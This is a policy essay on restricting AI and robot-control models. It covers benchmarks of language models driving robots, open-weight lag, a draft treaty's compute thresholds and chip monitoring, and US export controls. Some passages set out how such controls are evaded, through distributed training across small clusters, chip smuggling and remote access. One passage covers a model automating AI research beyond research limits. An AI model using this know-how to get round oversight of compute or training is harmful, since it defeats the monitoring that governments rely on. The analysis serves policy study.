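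These models are much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks than on the one task an owner has trained them for. Spirit v1.5, an open model from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, led a January 2026 test of 30 everyday tasks on real robots with a success rate of 50.33%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). No other model got above 50%. In November another Chinese company, X Square Robot, announced WALL-OSS-1.0, which succeeded in 55.1% of 312 real-robot tasks without any demonstrations of them. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) adds that the company has promised to publish the weights but has so far released only test versions of a smaller variant. The two tests used different tasks, so the five-point difference means little.

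A robot with a 50% success rate would be too unreliable for a commercial dishwasher-loading service. The failures matter less to a person who wants a robot to do something harmful once and can keep trying. Commercial usefulness is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

### What general AI models add

General language models make robots easier to build by supplying know-how. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could ask the AI model Claude for help completed its tasks in about half the time taken by the team that couldn't. According to a follow-up by Anthropic, by June 2026 the newer Claude Opus 4.7 could do a number of the programming tasks itself, in about the same time on each repeat. So even if a ban removed every robotics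 tutorial from the internet, a general model could supply much of the missing information.

These models can also operate the robot. The most informative test so far is the simulated humanoid test that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. In it, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote and ran code to move the robot. Each task had ten scored scenes, which differed in room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

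Three of the tasks required working out an answer before moving: playing a melody, finding checkmate in one move, and adding a number on an abacus. Three involved picking things up and putting them away, and three involved assembly or pouring. The last required the robot to walk to a goal without disturbing any packages. The criteria were strict. To pass the coffee task, for example, the robot had to pour at least 150 millilitres through a filter and spill no more than 5%.

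In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine models walked the robot to its goal every time, but they were much worse at grasping. In 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. When a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a side experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the models broke it at least once, even though they were told in the instructions that it was fragile.

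Progress has been fast. Counting partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

The 61% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a language model could run a humanoid in someone's kitchen. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the language models didn't have to. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Someone building a robot at home would need that controller too. The sample was also small, with ten episodes per task. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of the piano, abacus and conveyor-belt tasks, but a model with a true success rate of 74% on a task would still do that about one time in twenty.

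The choice of tasks also affects which model ranks first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes RoboDojo, another simulated test with 42 tasks, where GPT-6 Astra briefly took first place ahead of specialised robot models. Astra excelled at tasks that needed what the article calls "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but it struggled to insert tubes into a rack. A few more precision tasks might have put another model first. Melody and chess tasks probably favour language models in the same way.

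Models struggle more with longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, released three days after the humanoid results, tests whether models can carry out complete workflows such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the nine models tested finished any of the 16 workflows when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. When the models could use free-floating grippers without a body's limits, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks. The models seem able to identify most of the steps, but one bad grasp early on can make all the later steps fail.

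The cost of using AI to control robots is falling for reasons that have little to do with the models. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average AI processing cost of $164 per attempt. With new software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all 10, at about $13 per attempt. The model was the same in both cases, so restricting new models would not have prevented this improvement.

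### How long closed models keep their lead

All nine models in the humanoid test were closed, so for now their developers can cut off a robot owner's access. How long they can do so depends on how quickly open-weight models match closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top open model in its data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

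Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same area, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's list also gives a lag of about seven months on a test that seems closer to robotics, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly.

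Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are, since developers can train for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. The longer estimate is probably the safer guide for new abilities that nobody has had time to train for, such as controlling a humanoid robot.

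Some open-weight models are too large for people to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, while a high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The Next Web reported that Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-weight model, in October. People with ordinary computers will have to rent a server or wait for smaller models.

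Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. Its later index data fit that estimate reasonably well. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on the index, slightly above the 143.4 of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model nine months earlier. The margin of error is several points either way. At half a byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

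If these lags also apply to robot control, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the humanoid test between about March and September 2027, and a model running on a home computer could match it by around the end of that year. This extrapolation is shaky because nobody has yet measured the lag for robot control. If it holds, restricting access to closed models would delay a given ability by months, unless the law also prevented the next open release. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to remove the limits its developer built in.

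### What has not spread

Good robot hands remain rare. The SO-101 has a simple two-part gripper. The HopeJR, an open humanoid arm with a hand, costs about €500 according to Cadene and colleagues, but an inexpensive hand doesn't give a robot the skill to use it. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. But it also quotes Karol Hausman, a cofounder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, saying that picking up a Coke can may be "very, very difficult".

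Robots may not need better hands as much as it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he badly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers can do. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks from video and more demonstrations. If that continues to work, robots lack data more than hardware.

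Robot training data is expensive because somebody usually has to move a robot to produce it, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written. Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot told the AFP news agency that robots could not yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data", The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports. Companies are now filming people at home and in textile workshops to collect more data. This gives firms with money and access to workplaces an advantage over hobbyists, although simulation could reduce it. The research institute Ai2 trained its open MolmoBot models entirely in simulation, and real robots running them can open drawers and doors, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

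Reliable components are scarce because they cost more. Shaw and colleagues found their hobby servos mechanically sensitive, and estimated that industrial ones would multiply the cost by three to ten. Safety is harder to achieve than reliability. John Black of Brain Corp, which makes floor-cleaning robots, told AFP that robots run by the new trained models were "nowhere close" to the necessary safety levels, because even their builders can't fully understand why they act as they do. Epoch AI notes in its review of autonomous robots that most industrial robots at work today follow a script or a human operator, which avoids this problem.

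Factory capacity has spread the least. Exame reports that Chinese factories can assemble a humanoid every ten minutes, a pace that would produce more than 52,000 a year if a plant ran day and night. By XLeRobot's estimate, a hobbyist can assemble two small tabletop SO-101 arms in 67 minutes, but printing the parts takes much longer. A law to limit the number of capable humanoids could therefore start with the factories.

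## Models of control: restricting chips and large training runs

The best reply to the argument that the tools are too widespread to restrict is that this is true of simple robots but not of the most capable AI models. Those models, including general ones that can now steer a robot arm, come from training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make those chips. A government that controlled the chips could limit the models without searching anyone's home.

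Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. It also cites an Epoch AI analyst's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁷ is a one followed by 27 zeros.

The most detailed plan for using this bottleneck comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on that draft and examines what could make such a regime impossible. No government has tried the plan, and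 Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses.

### The regime, step by step

Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. The upper limit is set low to leave a margin for better training methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about three times that limit.

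Training hobby robots falls far below these limits. The SO-101's brick-and-bowl policy can be trained in an hour on a gaming card, using fewer than 10¹⁸ operations. Adapting the larger π0 model for eight hours, even on a top data-centre chip at full speed, uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/350 of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft also exempts research on "robotics for specific tasks".

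To enforce the threshold, countries would have to move their larger clusters of AI chips into declared data centres within 120 days. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to be exempt could reach the ceiling only very slowly. Owners would keep their chips, though some small owners would have to use theirs remotely.

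Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is well below the size they are confident agencies could detect.

Inspectors would also track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because the supply chain is so narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. China has its own, smaller supply chain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's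 data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. They could monitor the power draw, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow network cables. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so a data centre with a slow network can run a model but not train a large one.

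Limits on chips and training runs would not work for long without limits on research, because better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models stronger or cheaper to train, along with research on faster AI chips. For the most dangerous topics, the ban would extend to teaching and publishing. Governments would interview researchers and track where they work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate. Perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, though tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

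Finally, the countries would have to check on each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, with sanctions against any state that builds superintelligence anyway and, ultimately, disruption of its project. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the inspection would need the consent of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on spying and whistleblowers where inspections are blocked.

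### Why the regime targets training

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore monitor training by watching the sites that hold at least 10,000 chips. If running a model were the dangerous act, they would have to watch every small business with a good server.

Governments would also have to act before a model is trained, because they could not undo the training afterwards. Even the largest open models fit on a portable drive, and no authority can find every copy of a published file. If a developer shared the weights with only a few partners, the police might reach those partners before the weights spread further, but could not confirm that none of them had passed on a copy.

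Even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of. Developers spread copies of the weights across the many chips they train on, and save more copies during training. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so a government that had destroyed a model could not prove it to a rival.

For these reasons, Barnett would stop training well before a model could cause a catastrophe by itself. He also counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. The most important case is a model that automates AI research. It would keep improving training methods on chips that the regime allows, and rules about human researchers would do little to slow it.

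A training threshold also doesn't count the operations used to run a model, which can greatly affect what the model achieves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Barnett thinks that running models on a dangerous scale may require large clusters, which the regime would already be monitoring.

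Robots would continue to improve under restrictions on chips and large training runs, because better control software can make an existing model more reliable, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in Robocurve's bottle test. The restrictions might delay a successor to Astra, but people could still use existing models and build on them.

### How quickly a threshold wears out

A fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today and an unmonitored cluster can supply 10²⁴. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the model needs 10²⁶ divided by gᵗ. The gap closes when gᵗ reaches 100, so

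t = ln(100) / ln(g).

The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates of it differ by a factor of twenty. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the operations needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year, which is the lowest estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group, put the gain at about sixfold. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, argued in a December 2025 blog post that "catch-up" progress might be sixtyfold. The table's rate of 1.5, for a world with strict research limits, is purely an assumption.

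| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until the gap closes, if the model needs 10²⁶ | If it needs 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Assumed effect of research limits | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 60 times | Scher's blog post | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The sixtyfold rate is probably too pessimistic here because it describes catch-up progress, in which a developer matches a capability that another has already reached. Under a working ban, nobody would have trained the dangerous model. A 16-chip cluster would also need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the finished model would arrive later than the table suggests.

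But progress is uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 11.4 years by almost five. After the gap had closed, a threefold yearly gain would reduce the hardware needed from 16 chips to one in another two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at that point, and think it would be wrong to try.

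The research limits therefore matter at least as much as the chip limits. Cutting the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5 would add about seven years, but nobody has shown that the limits could slow research that much. Even a perfect count of the world's chips would add only a few years if research continued at its historical pace.

The starting figure of 10²⁶ is also in doubt. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some had advanced the state of the art. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, about 11,700 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is near the bottom of Barnett's range.

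*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply points out that the word "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models used more. A limit of 10²⁶ would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026, though the disclosure doesn't refute the idea of a threshold. Scher and colleagues' ceiling is a hundred times lower and may well have caught those models.

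Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models on its own, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

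Another option is to measure the model instead of the computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make the model much more capable.

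### Scattered and smuggled chips

The calculation assumed a single unmonitored cluster. Ten working together would supply 10²⁵ operations, which would halve the waiting times for a model that needs 10²⁶ and eliminate them for one that needs 10²⁵. A hundred clusters would supply 10²⁶ even with no gain in efficiency. This would take two years and 1,600 H100s, which cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, assuming slow connections between the sites did not delay training.

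Distributed training, in which distant computers work on one model, is already in use. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. Under the draft treaty, clusters that share a workload count as one, so the arrangement would be illegal, but it would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he admits that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic. Governments could also lower the limit below 16 chips, but that would intrude on more people.

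Smuggling can also get around chip restrictions. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a technology company's cofounder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At roughly $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 80,000 chips. If the charge is true, a single scheme moved enough hardware to train a frontier model.

The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 provided as much computing power as 2 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of half a per cent of those TPUs, the missing chips would equal 10,000 H100s. Monitoring only the leading developers would not be enough, because together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

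Chips that can report their location would make smuggling harder. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location is verified, because a smuggler would turn off an optional check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months. Older chips would need refitting, and inspectors would first have to find them.

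### What the United States has tried

Export controls are the part of this scheme that governments have used. They aim to keep advanced American technology from China and other rivals, not to stop everyone from training large models, so their record is only partial evidence of whether a general restriction would work.

The rules change often. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, eased its licence policy for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

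Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad over the internet. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

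The rule goes further than an export ban. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres sharing a workload are counted together, and that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their use changes. Suppliers must ask whether the data centre has checked who owns its customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, so they can't avoid it by having an intermediary do the training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

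Even if everyone complies, the rule allows substantial training runs. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would reach their 10²⁴ ceiling in about 16 days and Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ would take more than four years. The rule therefore restricts the largest runs but does little to limit the medium-sized ones that better methods are making more powerful.

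The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A data centre might argue in court that BIS has claimed a power Congress never gave it. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

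### Objections to a global regime

Scher and colleagues accept that under a worldwide halt, people would lose the benefits of better AI, industry and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They argue that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts consider about right, would justify these losses. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could reasonably reject the whole plan. The losses could also be larger than the draft suggests. Barnett writes that if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips, which would take away the existing models too.

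Military secrecy seems harder to overcome. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own large computers and don't want foreign inspectors near them. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer visitors. Barnett adds that satellite images, power supplies and purchase records can reveal a good deal from outside, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But Scher and colleagues' draft would give the lightest inspections to the places where a government could most easily hide a project. They also worry that unequal treatment would look unfair.

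Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it here because a limit on chips would otherwise fail within years. They try to keep the restriction narrow by exempting applications such as medical diagnosis. The boundary would still be hard to draw in robotics. A method that helps a robot arm fold laundry might also help general models learn from less data, and a regulator would have to decide whether its inventor could publish it.

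A body that tracks chips and interviews scientists could abuse its power. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a treaty. If it is decades away, the treaty would impose surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

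## Historical cases: which bans on technology held and which failed

No government has tried a worldwide limit on training runs, so evidence about how well one would work must come from restrictions on other technologies. Six are worth comparing: US export controls on encryption, the attempt to suppress a program that unlocked DVDs, alcohol Prohibition, the treaties on nuclear and on biological weapons, and the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing. They differ in whether violators needed something scarce, whether anyone could see a violation, how badly people wanted the forbidden thing, what they could use instead, and who enforced the rule.

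### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government had classed encryption as a munition since 1954, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is one of about a trillion possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial and error. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

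Stronger encryption was already available abroad by then. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated whether he had broken the arms export law. Tailored Access' *Looking Back at the Start of the Crypto Wars* quotes his recollection that the investigation made PGP more popular, and that the government dropped it in early 1996. The export rules did not cover books, so Zimmermann's supporters also printed the source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into a computer.

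*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States as of May 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits. A group that campaigned against US export controls paid for part of the survey, but an appendix lists every product, so readers can check the count.

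A count of products doesn't show how many people used them, though. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 study in which the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, reported that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from building better security into general-purpose programs. So the controls didn't keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it, but they probably delayed it by several years for the much larger number of people who used whatever software came with their computer. That delay was useful to an agency that wanted to read ordinary communications.

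American companies bore much of the cost of US export controls on encryption. According to a 1998 advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote, the German firm Brokat went from almost nothing to half of the European internet banking market in four years because it could sell banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

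The US government also tried building a constraint into the technology. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, a microchip that would strongly encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. Two agencies would each hold half of each key and release it to police who had legal authority. Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough chips to make Clipper the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a 2015 paper from the US think tank New America, reports that only two of 320 public comments were favourable and that 80% of Americans in a March 1994 poll opposed the chip. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In June 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the government's access mechanism and keep the encryption.

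Clipper's designers controlled the hardware, kept the algorithm secret and allowed only one supplier. A mandated robot language would have none of those advantages, and it would face the competition that Leahy described. A new count of encryption products in 2016, Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, found that 546 of the 865 came from outside the United States, beyond the reach of an American mandate.

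### The NSA's request in 2026

The dispute returned in a different form in December 2026, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with it. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the request also involved Google, to a lesser extent. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but told the government that they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

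OpenAI and Anthropic answered in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies intend to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

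The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field, having cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

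Her point is decisive against a pause meant to keep the weaknesses secret for good. It is less decisive against a temporary delay, because everyone needs time to move to the new standards. But a pause would slow a foreign laboratory only by leaving it less to steal or imitate, and it would also stop American researchers from learning which systems to repair first. Continuing the research but keeping the results secret avoids the second problem, provided that the companies can keep thieves out.

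The NSA was in a better position than the officials who had pursued Zimmermann. Anyone with a computer could copy PGP, but very few companies have the unreleased models needed to find these weaknesses, so the agency knew whom to ask. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, under arrangements it does not publicise. Scientists in a small field have also paused risky work voluntarily, as influenza researchers did in January 2012 when they agreed to stop certain experiments on the H5N1 virus for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. But those researchers had no competitor who would gain billions by continuing.

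### Forbidding what people can make at home

The Content Scramble System encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show the film. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two anonymous collaborators published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. One licensed player had protected its key badly, and that one key was enough to work out the rest of the system.

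The film studios sued in New York in January 2000 and quickly won an order against the hacker magazine 2600, which had posted DeCSS. The magazine took the program down but linked to other sites that carried it, and by July it listed nearly five hundred. Others printed the code on T-shirts, and in 2001 two programmers at MIT fitted the method into seven lines of code. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003, and the studios' allies dropped a separate case in California in 2004.

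The film studios had much more success against businesses that sold DVD-copying software. 321 Studios, an American company that sold it openly, closed in August 2004 after losing in court. It had an address, a bank account and customers who needed to find it. The law could remove its product from shops, but people could still download a free equivalent. A ban on selling robot software would work in roughly the same way.

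Prohibition banned a physical product with no scarce ingredient. From January 1920 to December 1933, the US constitution forbade making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Sugar, fruit and yeast remained on sale. The federal government began enforcement with about 1,500 agents for 106 million people, or one for every 70,000.

No official figures exist for drinking during Prohibition, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated it in 1991 from alcohol-related deaths, arrests and mental-hospital admissions. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to between 60% and 70%, by which time the black market had matured. A law that cut robot injuries by 30% to 40% might be justified, but one that cut attempts to build a superintelligence by the same amount would achieve very little.

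### Weapons with and without a scarce ingredient

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium enriched to around 90% uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Natural uranium contains 0.7%. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants, and making plutonium takes a reactor, so inspectors have facilities to visit and material to weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb and tries to account for far smaller quantities.

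The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its bombs once an international system was preventing everyone else from building them. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one group of researchers drew a lesson for AI from this, that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this problem, since it would halt development while American companies are ahead. The review also finds a more hopeful lesson, that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

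The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a partial ban. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised eventual disarmament, while the others gave up the option in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Governments have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The treaty was not the only reason, because many states could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead of building their own weapons. Civilian technology could also be used to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

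The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, went further on paper by banning the weapons for everyone. But it has no inspectors, and vaccine makers use the same equipment needed to grow dangerous microbes. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and turned anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

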